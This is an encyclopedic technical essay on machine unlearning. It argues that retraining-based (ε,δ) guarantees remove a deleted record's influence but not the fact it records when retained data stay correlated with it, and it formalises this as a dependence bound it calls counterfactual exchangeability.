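# Counterfactual exchangeability in machine unlearning: when retained data reveal what was forgotten

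## What an unlearning guarantee promises

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data, or their effects, from a trained machine-learning model. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data, and machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover trained models as well as databases. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this reading as common in the field but legally unsettled. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists other things researchers now try to remove from models, including copyrighted books, artistic styles, toxic language, data planted by attackers, and knowledge that could help someone develop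 biological or chemical weapons.

Deleting a stored record does not change a model that has already trained on it. Cao and Yang gave the field its name in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). They describe a colleague who lent his laptop to a friend, who used it to search for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept arriving on the colleague's phone even after he deleted the search from his history. Cao and Yang call everything a system computes from a piece of data, directly or indirectly, the data's lineage. In a large neural network, the lineage of one training example runs through millions or billions of weights, none of which belongs to that example alone, so there is no equivalent of a database row to delete.

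### The definition

A deletion request divides the full training data D into the forget set F and the retained data R. A learning algorithm A takes a dataset and returns a model. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so A(D) stands for a distribution over possible models, and the developer gets one draw from it. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model, D and F, and returns a repaired model, U(A(D), D, F).

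The obvious way to honour the request is to discard the old model and train a new one on R. The result, A(R), is the retraining reference, and F cannot have influenced it because F was not used in training. U performs exact unlearning if the models it produces have exactly the same distribution as A(R). *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that two models with different weights may come from the same data, and two models with the same weights may come from different data. The definition therefore compares distributions, since comparing a single pair of models cannot show whether unlearning was exact.

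Full retraining can take weeks for a large model, and researchers therefore accept a near match. U achieves (ε,δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, this guarantee is the same as exact unlearning. Its form comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the output of a computation. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) interprets δ as an upper limit on the probability that the bound set by ε fails.

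Suppose δ is zero and an observer examines a model to find out whether it once trained on F and then went through unlearning, or never trained on F. Examining the model can shift the observer's odds by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so someone who starts at even odds ends between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. For ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72, and the same person can reach 73 per cent. Someone who starts at one per cent ends at no more than 1.1 per cent in the first case and 2.7 per cent in the second. So ε = 1 still keeps the probability low for an observer who starts out thinking it unlikely that the model trained on F, but it is a weak limit for one who already half suspects it. The bound applies only to whether the model ever trained on F.

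### From lineage to certificates

Bogen and colleagues trace the idea of unlearning, which is older than the name, to work more than twenty years ago on "decremental learning" for support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. Cao and Yang contributed a general method and a measure called completeness, which is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a system retrained from scratch make the same prediction, even if it is wrong. Their method rewrites learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums. For example, Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, uses counts of how many harmful and harmless programs contain a given feature, so forgetting a program only requires subtracting it from those counts. The subtraction took under a second, compared with over a day for retraining.

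Comparing predictions works well for an algorithm that always returns the same model from the same data. For randomised algorithms, Cao and Yang accepted agreement with any one of the systems that retraining might have produced. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard, requiring that the model after a deletion and the retrained model be equal in distribution. Bourtoule and colleagues set the same standard and met it by splitting the training data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' votes. On a deletion request, they retrain only the model whose shard held the deleted point.

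Guo and colleagues showed that a model's weights can be very close to those of the retrained model and still reveal that a deleted point was in the training data. In their example, a linear model has a separate weight for each training point, and that weight is zero unless the point was in the data. If an unlearning algorithm shrinks the weight almost to zero, the remaining nonzero value proves that the point was there. Their own method moves the weights towards the retrained solution in one correcting step and masks the remaining error with random noise, which they build into the training objective in advance. The noise allows them to prove an ε bound, and the literature calls a method with such a proof certified.

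Certified work since then has kept this scheme and refined its parts. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, measure closeness by Rényi divergence, another distance between distributions, with an adjustable order α. By the rule in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a Rényi bound of ε implies (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-unlearning. For example, a Rényi bound of 0.1 at α = 101 gives an ε of about 0.22 in the older definition when δ is one in a hundred thousand. Radić and colleagues also prove that an unlearning algorithm with access only to the trained model and F must sometimes fail, because two datasets can produce the same model but require very different models once F is removed. Most current research, according to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), checks the (ε,δ) definition by experiment rather than by proof.

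The target has hardly changed across these definitions. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely language-model researchers use the word "unlearning", leaves the measure of distance open but holds that the baseline is always retraining on the data without F. Some definitions also accept the output of any suitable algorithm that never sees F as the reference. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a definition of this kind and frames it in terms of privacy, with F private and R public. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) uses the same asymmetry to add less noise than differential privacy requires, since the algorithm doesn't have to hide R. Treating R as public is a reasonable convention for a data engineer, but how well it protects the person who made the request depends a lot on what R contains.

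### Record, influence and fact

A record is an entry in someone's storage. Its influence is how training on it changed the model. The fact is what the record states about the world, which other records may also state or imply. Someone who files a deletion request may want any of these gone, and removing one does not remove the others. The owner of the laptop deleted the record but kept its influence. A company could do the reverse by retraining its model without the record but forgetting to clear its backups.

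Suppose a hospital trains a model on its files. One record gives a patient's diagnosis, Parkinson's disease. A second record, from the pharmacy, shows that she takes levodopa, a drug that doctors prescribe for Parkinson's and little else. She asks the hospital to delete the diagnosis, so F is the first record. R contains the second, along with the files of thousands of other patients, from which any competent model will learn what levodopa is for. The hospital retrains from scratch on R. The new model is a draw from A(R), so it meets the definition exactly, with ε and δ both zero. It still outputs Parkinson's when a user asks what this patient probably suffers from.

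Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score taken from earlier work. A training example's score is the probability that a model trained on all the data gets the example right, minus the probability that a model trained on everything except that example does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on the full files name the patient's diagnosis correctly 99 times in 100, and models trained on R do so 90 times in 100. The deleted record then raises accuracy on that answer by nine percentage points. Exact unlearning must lower accuracy to 90 percent and no further, because the unlearned models have to match models retrained on R. More generally, Triantafillou and colleagues state that unlearning under the standard definition removes only the additional knowledge that the model has because it trained on F.

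Ginart and colleagues remark that even an operation that outputs the entire dataset in the clear could support deletion. If A publishes D, then U need only publish R for the unlearning to be exact, even though R would still reveal the patient's prescription.

Some people who ask for data to be removed object only to its influence on the model. A firm that discovers planted samples in the training data of its spam filter wants the filter to behave as though the attacker had never sent them, and doesn't care what the samples say. A Biobank participant who withdraws may object only to the use of her data. The definition suits both of these requests, but it doesn't suit the patient's if she wanted to keep her illness private. It may also disappoint a developer who removes a paper on designing novel viruses in the hope that the model will then be unable to help with the task. Bogen and colleagues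 give the example of Spiderman. An image model retrained without any copyrighted images of him could still produce something that looks like him, since such models generalise beyond what they have seen. An output filter has the opposite defect. If the hospital blocks the word "Parkinson's" whenever the patient's name comes up, it hides the fact in the answers but leaves the record's influence in the weights.

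It is easy to confuse removing a record's influence on a model with removing the fact it records, and researchers do this as well as patients. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives retraining on the remaining data as the ideal, but defines a request as a set of entities whose forget set is the model's knowledge about them. These goals are the same only if nothing can be learned about the entities from the remaining data. That is sometimes true, but the definition of (ε,δ)-unlearning includes no check for it.

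The hospital's certificate is true, but it is a statement about A(R), which can reveal whatever R reveals. Reading it as a guarantee about the diagnosis requires a further premise, which U cannot supply because U succeeds perfectly when it reproduces A(R). A guarantee about influence becomes a guarantee about the fact only if, roughly, R would have looked the same whatever F had contained. This condition has no settled name in the field and may be called counterfactual exchangeability.

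## The exchangeability condition and how retained data break it

Suppose a clerk at the hospital had typed "migraine" instead of "Parkinson's" into the patient's record, and the rest of the files were unchanged. After her deletion request, the hospital would retrain on the same R, so the retrained models would have the same distribution. Replacing F with other content does not change the retraining reference if R stays fixed, a property that may be called replacement invariance. Retraining from scratch satisfies it by construction.

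Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, require any reference to satisfy replacement invariance. They say this is immediate for retraining. They need to prove it for their own reference, which follows a model through a series of deletion requests, because the early updates were made while the group now being deleted was still in the training data.

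Replacement invariance can look like a promise of secrecy, but holding R fixed is an odd thing to do if one wants to know what R reveals. The clerk's slip produces files in which a woman with migraine takes levodopa. Someone trying to work out her illness would give that case almost no weight, since doctors do not prescribe levodopa for migraine. Such an observer asks how probable the retained files are under each diagnosis, and learns nothing from them only if

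P(R | F = f) = P(R | F = f′)

for all contents f and f′ that the observer thinks possible. This is counterfactual exchangeability. P stands for the observer's beliefs about how the data came about, before any look at the model. In the hospital the condition fails badly, because a levodopa prescription is likely if the diagnosis is Parkinson's and very unlikely if it is migraine.

The equation requires equal probabilities, but the files themselves can differ. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a mathematical treatment of counterfactuals without interventions, places the actual and counterfactual worlds in one probability space. In one example, someone flips a coin once in each world. The two flips might always agree or might be independent. Either way, heads has probability one half in both worlds, so a person who sees only one flip cannot tell which world it came from.

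### Had the data never been collected

A related condition concerns whether F was present rather than what it contained. It holds if R would have been the same had nobody ever collected F. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion with a comparison of this kind. It compares a "real world", where a user sends data to a company and later asks for its deletion, with an "ideal world", where the same user stays silent throughout. The company complies if its memory and its communications with everyone else have nearly the same distribution in both worlds.

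Garg and colleagues saw that users can defeat this definition by their own actions. For example, suppose a company computes each user's pseudonym by applying a secret permutation to their real name. A user registers, then opens a second account using the pseudonym as the name. If the first account is deleted, the real name can still be recovered by reversing the permutation on the name in the second account. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the user to send messages only to the company and to ask for the deletion of everything sent to it. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) considers the tradeoff in this kind of restriction. Its stricter standard, deletion-as-confidentiality, does not let users communicate freely with other people, while the looser deletion-as-control does but requires only that the effect of the data be absent after the deletion.

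Either the presence condition or the content condition can hold while the other fails. The pharmacy would have recorded the levodopa even if nobody had ever entered the diagnosis in the hospital's files, so the presence condition holds for the patient's record, although R reveals her illness. If the hospital instead opened an identical follow-up file for everyone who receives a diagnosis, whatever it is, her file would fail the presence condition because it would not exist without her diagnosis. It would still meet the content condition because it contains no clue to the disease. The content condition matters more to someone who wants to hide which illness she has.

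### The word "exchangeability"

In statistics, a sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged (*Counterfactual reasoning*, 2025). Causal inference uses the word for a comparison between groups. For observational studies, NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* defines exchangeability to mean that the outcomes people would have with and without a treatment are independent of who actually received it, after accounting for measured characteristics such as sex. The treated and untreated groups could then have swapped places without biasing the comparison.

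Counterfactual exchangeability treats the possible contents of F as interchangeable. It is a stricter condition than exchangeability in causal inference, which a well-run drug trial satisfies even if the drug works and outcomes therefore depend on treatment. Counterfactual exchangeability fails if F and R are dependent at all, whether because F influenced R, R influenced F, or something else influenced both.

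Unlearning researchers do not seem to use the phrase "counterfactual exchangeability". The closest concept is an assumption in *Conformal Unlearning* (2025), a paper on predictors that return a set of candidate answers with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right one. The paper assumes that the data for calibrating the predictor and the data to forget are exchangeable in the ordinary statistical sense, which is different from assuming that the forgotten data F are independent of the retained data R.

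### How far a release can shift the odds

When exchangeability fails, it may fail slightly or completely, and a single number can express the difference. Let κ, the dependence bound, be the largest value of

log [ P(R = r | F = f) / P(R = r | F = f′) ]

over all retained datasets r and all pairs of contents f and f′ that the observer thinks possible. If κ is zero, the two probabilities are equal for every r, so κ = 0 is the same condition as exchangeability.

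Now suppose that U satisfies pure ε-unlearning, with δ equal to zero, and that an observer sees only the released model m. Suppose too that the deletion request gives no hint of the content, an assumption that fails when the choice of what to delete is itself revealing. The probability of m given content f is an average over the datasets that might have remained:

P(m | f) = Σ P(r | f) · Pr[U returns m, given r and f]

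≤ e^ε · Σ P(r | f) · Pr[A(r) = m]

≤ e^(ε+κ) · Σ P(r | f′) · Pr[A(r) = m]

≤ e^(2ε+κ) · Σ P(r | f′) · Pr[U returns m, given r and f′]

= e^(2ε+κ) · P(m | f′)

The second line replaces the unlearned model with the retrained one, which introduces a factor of e^ε. The third exchanges f for f′ in the probabilities of the retained data, which introduces a factor of e^κ. Replacement invariance leaves Pr[A(r) = m] unchanged in this step. The fourth line returns from the retrained model to the unlearned one, which introduces another factor of e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds between f and f′ after seeing the model are the earlier odds multiplied by P(m | f)/P(m | f′), so they can shift by at most a factor of e^(2ε+κ) in either direction.

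When δ is above zero, the same steps add a term of δ(1 + e^(ε+κ)) to the inequality, so the certificate's failure probability also grows with the dependence.

Under exchangeability the factor is e^(2ε), so a small ε limits what the model reveals about the content of F. Exact unlearning sets ε to zero and leaves a factor of e^κ. Bringing U closer to retraining cannot lower κ, because κ depends only on the data and the observer's beliefs about them. If some r is possible under f but impossible under f′, the ratio's denominator is zero and κ is infinite. This is the case of logical implication, in which the retained data rule out one of the candidates.

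κ is a ceiling. A model that returned the same answer whatever its training data would shift nobody's odds, however revealing R was. At the other extreme, the publish-everything operation that Ginart and colleagues mention shifts the odds by the full ratio for whatever R remains. Trained models lie somewhere between, and where they lie depends on how much of R they have absorbed and on what a user can get out of them. The ratio for the R that actually remains may also be far below the maximum over all possible ones. An infinite κ thus means that this argument offers no protection, which is weaker than a proof that the model leaks.

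κ closely resembles max-influence, a quantity used in research on privacy for correlated data. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) uses max-influence within a framework that limits what observers can infer about chosen secrets. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020) describes it as the greatest divergence between the distributions of a set of variables under two values of another variable. If R is the set and F is the other variable, this divergence is κ.

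### Rules, correlations and ordinary learning

In *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) use a small table of employees to show how a deleted value can still be inferred from the data around it. Someone asks the company to delete employee e5's salary band, B4. The rest of the table stays.

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Salary band |
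|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | B4 |
| e2 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | B4 |
| e3 | Ads | SWE | L5 | m10 | B5 |
| e4 | Infra | SRE | L4 | m12 | B4 |
| e5 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | (deleted) |

The company assigns one pay band to each level, and every other employee at L4 is in band B4. An observer who knows this rule can infer the deleted band with certainty. If the deleted band had been B5, the retained row could not contain L4, so κ is infinite. Erasing the value from disk more thoroughly would not prevent this.

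Suppose the company also deletes e5's level. Chakraborty and colleagues list two further routes to the salary. Pay is standard for a given job within a team, and each manager supervises a limited range of levels, which limits the possible bands. In this table, neither route determines e5's band. Three other employees have the same team and title as e5, two in B4 and one in B5. The same three employees have e5's manager, so the manager's name adds no information. If the observer counts those rows, the odds are two to one in favour of B4.

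Four rows are too few to support much, but they show the difference between a confident guess and a shift in the odds. Three of the four remaining employees are in B4, so an observer who ignored team and title would put the odds of B4 at three to one. In this example, looking at team and title makes the observer slightly less sure of the truth. κ limits this shift but not the accuracy of the observer's initial guess.

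Several weak clues can together make a fact nearly certain. Suppose an observer thinks the answer to a yes/no question is equally likely to be yes or no. Three retained records each match the true answer with probability 0.8, independently given that answer. A record that points to "yes" is four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no (0.8 against 0.2). If all three records point the same way, the odds for that answer are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.5 per cent, and κ is log 64, about 4.16. All three agree a little more than half the time. Otherwise, two of them cancel out and the odds are only 4 to 1.

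A better certificate hardly helps here. With the approximate method at ε = 0.1, the limit on the odds is 64 × e^0.2, or about 78 to 1, a probability of 98.7 per cent. Full retraining lowers this only to 98.5 per cent. The independence of the records matters much more. If the second and third were copies of the first, κ would fall to log 4, about 1.39, and with full retraining the observer could not get beyond 80 per cent.

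Dependence between people can be milder than this. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* gives an example with four people in close contact, whose chances of having flu are linked. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four cases are 0.1, 0.15, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1. If one of the four deletes her flu status and the other three records remain, κ is log(8/3), or about 0.98. If all three contacts are ill, an observer who started at even odds that she had flu ends at about 73 per cent. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) conclude from the example of infectious disease that a database without one person's record is not a risk-free baseline for that person, because other records may contain strong clues. A baseline certain to be risk-free would have to leave out everyone she might have infected, directly or through others. In the worst case,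 that would leave the database empty and useless.

Someone trying to remove such links may also overlook some of them. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes a recruiting model that favoured men because most of its training data came from men. Removing the explicit markers of gender did not fix the bias, because correlated features such as attendance at an all-women college remained.

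Dependence doesn't require a special link between two people either. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) considers forget sets drawn at random from the training data, a common choice in experiments. Such a set resembles the retained data statistically, so a retrained model does as well on it as on fresh test data, which for most modern tasks means high accuracy. An unlearning method that pushes accuracy on the forgotten examples below that level moves the model away from the retrained one.

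Records can also be exchangeable in the ordinary statistical sense without being counterfactually exchangeable. Suppose an observer of the salary table knows nothing of the pay rule and regards every share of L4 staff in band B4, from none to all, as equally likely. The L4 employees are then exchangeable in the ordinary sense, since their order carries no information, but each one's band is evidence about the others'. Three retained L4 employees in B4 raise the odds that e5 is in B4 from even to 4 to 1, and 99 would raise them to 100 to 1. For an observer who already knew the true share, the same rows would add no information about e5. κ can therefore differ between two observers of the same model, so a data controller who reports κ has to state whose beliefs it describes.

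Much of the dependence that breaks exchangeability is also what makes a model useful. A model that predicts strangers' salaries from their level will predict e5's too. If κ had to be zero for an observer who has not yet learned such patterns, that observer could learn nothing from the retained data that applies to the person who left.

### The assumption inside a proof

Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, state the missing premise explicitly and use it in their proofs. Their method has the developer prepare before any removal request arrives by transforming the training data D into a protected version, training a base model on it, and then briefly fine-tuning that model on the original data to recover accuracy. When someone asks to have their data removed, the developer discards the fine-tuned model and fine-tunes the base model again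 on R alone. F can then influence the released model only through the protected data.

The paper offers two kinds of protection. Probabilistic k-anonymity shuffles identifying details, such as postcode and age, among groups of at least k similar records, so that an intruder can match a person to the right record with probability at most 1/k. Differential privacy adds noise to the values. Proposition 1 states that people in the forget set keep probabilistic k-anonymity after unlearning, and Proposition 2 states the same for differential privacy.

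In both proofs, the base model inherits the protection because further processing cannot undo it, a property known as immunity to post-processing. This property covers anything computed from the protected data alone, but the second round of fine-tuning also uses R in its original, unprotected form. The proofs therefore need the assumption of "no known dependencies between forgotten and retained data" to conclude that fine-tuning adds no information about F. For a single forgotten record under differential privacy, the reasoning that led to κ gives a limit of e^(ε+κ) on the shift in the odds, where ε is now the noise parameter. The ε in Proposition 2 gives the full limit only if κ is zero.

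Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues remark that the assumption is found throughout the unlearning literature, often implicitly. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, claim more narrowly that retraining is a reasonable objective for privacy only if the remaining data share little information with the people whose data were deleted, and that traditional definitions implicitly assume this. This narrower claim is better because a request that concerns only a record's influence requires no assumption about R.

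Lu and colleagues measure the dependence by mutual information, the average amount that observing one thing reveals about another. This average can be tiny even when the retained data fully reveal a few people's deleted data. For example, suppose a retained registry lists a patient if and only if she has a condition that affects one person in ten thousand. The mutual information between her deleted diagnosis and the registry is only about 0.0015 bits, because for nearly everyone the registry confirms what an observer would have guessed anyway. But for a patient who has the condition, the registry reveals the diagnosis with certainty, and κ is infinite.

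Lu and colleagues also argue that a system which trains on and stores only a subset of its data leaks no more about deleted records than the full retained data would. This holds if the choice of subset didn't depend on what the deleted records contained. Their proof takes the division of the retained data into stored and unstored parts as given, but the division itself can reveal information about the deleted records. For example, a system might store record a if the deleted value was 0 and record b if it was 1. The full retained data contain both records in either case and reveal nothing about the value, while the stored subset reveals it. One of Lu and colleagues' own cases is support vectors, the borderline examples that fix the boundary of a support vector machine. Which examples become support vectors depends on the whole dataset, including points that are later deleted. An estimate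 of κ for such a system has to account for how the stored records were selected as well as what they contain.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' assumption is considerably weaker than exchangeability because it rules out only "known" dependencies between F and R. They make the developer responsible for ensuring that no dependencies remain, but add that, in any case, they assume the adversary knows of none to exploit. Under this second assumption, R may contain many clues about F, provided that nobody who examines the model can recognise them. The ratio κ must then equal one under the adversary's beliefs, but it may take any value under the true probabilities.

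A lasting guarantee should not depend on the adversary's ignorance, because a model may stay in use for years and a connection that nobody knows of now may later appear in a textbook. The model can sometimes also make the connection for the adversary. Someone who has never heard of levodopa can ask the hospital's model what the patient suffers from and still get the right answer. The assumption of ignorance would therefore have to cover every connection the model can make for the user, which for a capable model comes close to requiring that there be no dependencies at all.

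The experiments in the same paper do not test the assumption. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues drew forget sets at random, 5 per cent of the training data in the main comparison, and ran an attack that tries to detect whether a record was in the training set. For neural networks trained on the three tables of personal data, the attack did little better than chance after unlearning, with both their method and full retraining. This is good evidence that attackers can no longer tell from the released models who was in the data, but it does not show whether somebody could infer a forgotten person's income or heart disease from the retained records.

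### Changing the record or supposing the fact otherwise

The two invariances correspond to two ways of imagining that F had been different. An interventional counterfactual changes one thing directly and otherwise alters only what that thing causes. The clerk's typing error is an intervention on the record. The pharmacy did not rely on the hospital's entry, so the prescription stays the same and R does not change. An evidential counterfactual conditions on F having been different, which also changes the beliefs connected with F. If the patient had migraine, she probably had no levodopa prescription. Exchangeability holds when conditioning on a different F leaves the probabilities for R unchanged, as the intervention on the record always does.

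The blog post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* shows that intervening and conditioning can both lead to strange conclusions. In its example, a witness at a murder trial blurts out that the accused once took part in a street brawl. The judge rules that the conviction is spent and tells the jury to reason as if the accused had not been in the brawl. However, the jurors have seen his gang tattoo and know that the whole gang took part. A juror who intervenes on the brawl alone has to believe that the accused belongs to the gang, that everyone in the gang fought, and that he did not fight. A juror who conditions must find another explanation for the tattoo, such as a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. As a third method, the post suggests imagining the nearest world in which the tattoo and the outburst are missing too, even though the juror knows that world is unreal.

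For the hospital, intervening on the record also differs from intervening on the illness. Suppose R contains the diagnosis of the patient's mother, who had an inherited form of Parkinson's. If a treatment had prevented the patient's illness, R would not contain her levodopa prescription but would still contain her mother's diagnosis, which her illness did not cause. Conditioning on the patient being healthy, by contrast, makes the mother's diagnosis less likely as well. An observer who wants to know whether the patient is ill will use both the prescription and the diagnosis as evidence, even though her illness caused only the prescription.

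The post concludes that the right counterfactual depends on why someone asks for it, and the same holds for a deletion request. If the patient objects that the hospital used her record, an intervention on the record describes her complaint exactly, and retraining without the record resolves it. If she objects to people finding out that she has Parkinson's, the comparison has to be evidential, because anyone who consults the model will reason that way.

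## The view that only the deleted records' influence must go

On the narrowest view of unlearning, a deletion request should remove only the deleted record's influence on the model, because other people supplied the evidence that remains. In the hospital's case, the pharmacy recorded the patient's prescription, and thousands of other patients supplied the files the model uses to learn what levodopa treats. None of them asked the hospital to delete anything. If her request could remove their records too, the model would get worse at recognising Parkinson's in other patients.

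The developer can also prove that it has kept such a promise. Suppose an observer has already read all of R and then examines the released model m. After exact unlearning, the probability of m is Pr[A(r) = m] whatever F contained, so by Bayes' rule

P(F = f | R = r, m) = P(F = f | R = r)

Given R, the release carries no further information about F. Under pure ε-unlearning, the probabilities of m under two contents f and f′ each lie within a factor of e^ε of Pr[A(r) = m], so seeing the model changes the odds between f and f′ by at most a factor of e^(2ε) for an observer who knows R. The bound does not depend on κ because this observer has already accounted for what R reveals about F. The developer therefore needs no assumption about how F and R are related.

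Suppose a pharmacist who has read the remaining files gives nine-to-one odds that a patient whose record was deleted has Parkinson's. After exact unlearning, the model leaves her estimate at 90 per cent. After approximate unlearning with ε = 0.1, it can raise her estimate to at most 91.7 per cent. An employer who can query the model but cannot open the files may start at one per cent and end near 90, because the model lets him draw conclusions that he could not have drawn before. The conditional guarantee does not limit that shift, so it suits a public dataset much better than a confidential medical one.

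### Limiting what a record causes

Researchers in differential privacy have long defended a similar limit. In a common example, a smoker joins a medical study, the study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. The finding hurts him, but the study would have reached it without him, so taking part did not cause the harm. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part.

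Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, express this reasoning mathematically. They wanted to settle a dispute over whether differential privacy assumes that people's data are independent. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both tell a survey whether they have a genetic disease, and the survey publishes its result through a differentially private algorithm. If an analyst conditions on Ada having the disease, Byron becomes more likely to have it too. Both entries then carry information about Ada, so the result can reveal more about her than ε alone would allow. If someone instead changes Ada's entry directly, Byron's stays the same, and the probability of any result changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

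Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to this limit on interventions, provided the limit holds for every possible population. The equivalence doesn't require people's data to be independent, an assumption that would be needed if the limit were on what conditioning reveals. The retraining guarantee is causal in the same sense, since it concerns the effect of including a record, not what other records reveal about the same person.

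However, differential privacy limits the effect of Byron's entry as well as Ada's, while retraining limits only the effect of the deleted record. Under differential privacy, even if Ada's illness affects both entries, the probability of a result can change by at most a factor of e^(2ε), about 1.22 for ε = 0.1. If Ada withdraws and a developer trains an ordinary model on the rest, nothing limits what the model reveals about Byron, or through him about Ada. The smoker's case is also easier to accept than the patient's, because the study used other people's data to establish a general fact about smoking, whereas the hospital's model also uses a retained record about the patient herself.

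### Untraining

Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the narrow goal "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Let C be all the examples of some concept in the training data, and let F be the ones that a developer has identified. Untraining aims for a model like one trained on everything except F, the usual retraining reference, while unlearning in their sense aims for a model like one trained on everything except C. The two goals coincide if F contains all of C.

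They illustrate the difference with a model that names shapes. The data contain many circles and few stars, and the forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still names the forgotten circles correctly, because it was trained on many others, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of both shapes, it gets every circle and every star wrong. If the model would have got all the forgotten examples right without training on them, untraining may require no change to the model, while unlearning the concept would still require a large one.

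The distinction affects which tests make sense. A membership-inference attack is meant to detect whether particular examples were in the training data, so it is a reasonable test of untraining. But a model can pass this test and still help with a dangerous task that it learned from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when developers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

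They class users' privacy requests as untraining. This is right for a person who objects to the use of her data, but neither term covers what the patient needs if she wants to hide her illness. Her prescription is evidence for a diagnosis, not an example of one. Removing the whole concept of Parkinson's would go much too far, since the model could no longer recognise the disease in anyone. A further goal, which some researchers call deep unlearning, is to remove one fact together with others that imply it.

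### Deletion in services that people share

Garg and colleagues defined deletion compliance for companies that store posts, logs and statistics as well as models, and whose users respond to one another. Their definition compares a user who deletes their data with one who stays silent. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* points out that no public bulletin board can meet this standard, because if Bob reads Alice's post before she deletes it, he can tell that she was there. The definition therefore requires secrecy from the start, even for users who never ask for deletion.

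Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate, and propose a version of compliance without the privacy requirement. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* objects that this version lets a company keep anything about a user that other people have already seen. For example, a bulletin board that logs who has read each post could keep a user's posts forever once anyone had read them.

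The same paper instead proposes deletion-as-control. Suppose Alice and others use a company's service until she asks for deletion. The test then replays only the others' messages to the company. The company complies if it could plausibly have reached its actual final state in the replay. More exactly, there must be a way to choose the company's random numbers for the replay so that they produce this state with probability at least 1 − δ and their distribution is within (ε,δ) of ordinary randomness.

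Deletion-as-control lets a company use and display Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, her data may affect the company only through what other people did in response to them. If Bob copied her posts and published them himself, the replay includes his copies, so they can stay on the board after hers have gone. Nobody would expect Bob to write Alice's words in a world without Alice, or a woman with migraine to take levodopa. The definition tolerates both mismatches because it holds other people's contributions fixed, since it concerns the company's conduct and not what those contributions reveal.

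For a trained model, deletion-as-control can require less than the retraining reference. A developer who trains once with differential privacy and then erases the dataset may ignore all later deletion requests, because no single person had much effect on the model. This developer can keep the original model even if everyone in the dataset asks for deletion, whereas the retraining reference would require a model trained on no data.

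### Requests that arrive one after another

The retraining reference is clear for a single deletion request, but with many requests the developer has to decide what each new release should resemble. The usual answer is a model retrained without any of the records deleted so far. Benarroch and colleagues object that this reference moves further from the original training data with each request, so known methods need more and more noise or computation.

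They propose a separate reference for each deletion request, which they call a counterfactual trajectory. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora leave a service in that order. Cora's reference is the model the developer would have reached by training without Cora's records from the start and then deleting Ann's and Ben's records exactly as it did in reality. Ann's and Ben's own certificates cover any traces their records left.

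Their Proposition 1 proves replacement invariance for this reference. Every dataset in Cora's trajectory omits her records, so no step can depend on what they contained. The proof also requires that the developer keep no hidden leftovers, such as cached gradients, and adjust its method only to the number, sizes and privacy levels of the requests. Another result shows that Cora's certificate stays valid through later deletions. But the three certificates together do not guarantee that the final model resembles one retrained without Ann, Ben and Cora.

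Cora's trajectory takes Ann's and Ben's requests as given, which makes sense only if they would have left even without her. Benarroch and colleagues state this as Assumption 5. For a request of a given size and privacy level, the probabilities of the other requests must not depend on whether its records were ever in the training set or on what those records contain. The assumption fails when the users of an organisation leave together. If Cora had persuaded her colleagues Ann and Ben to leave, they would have stayed in a world without her, and the trajectory would describe something that could not have happened.

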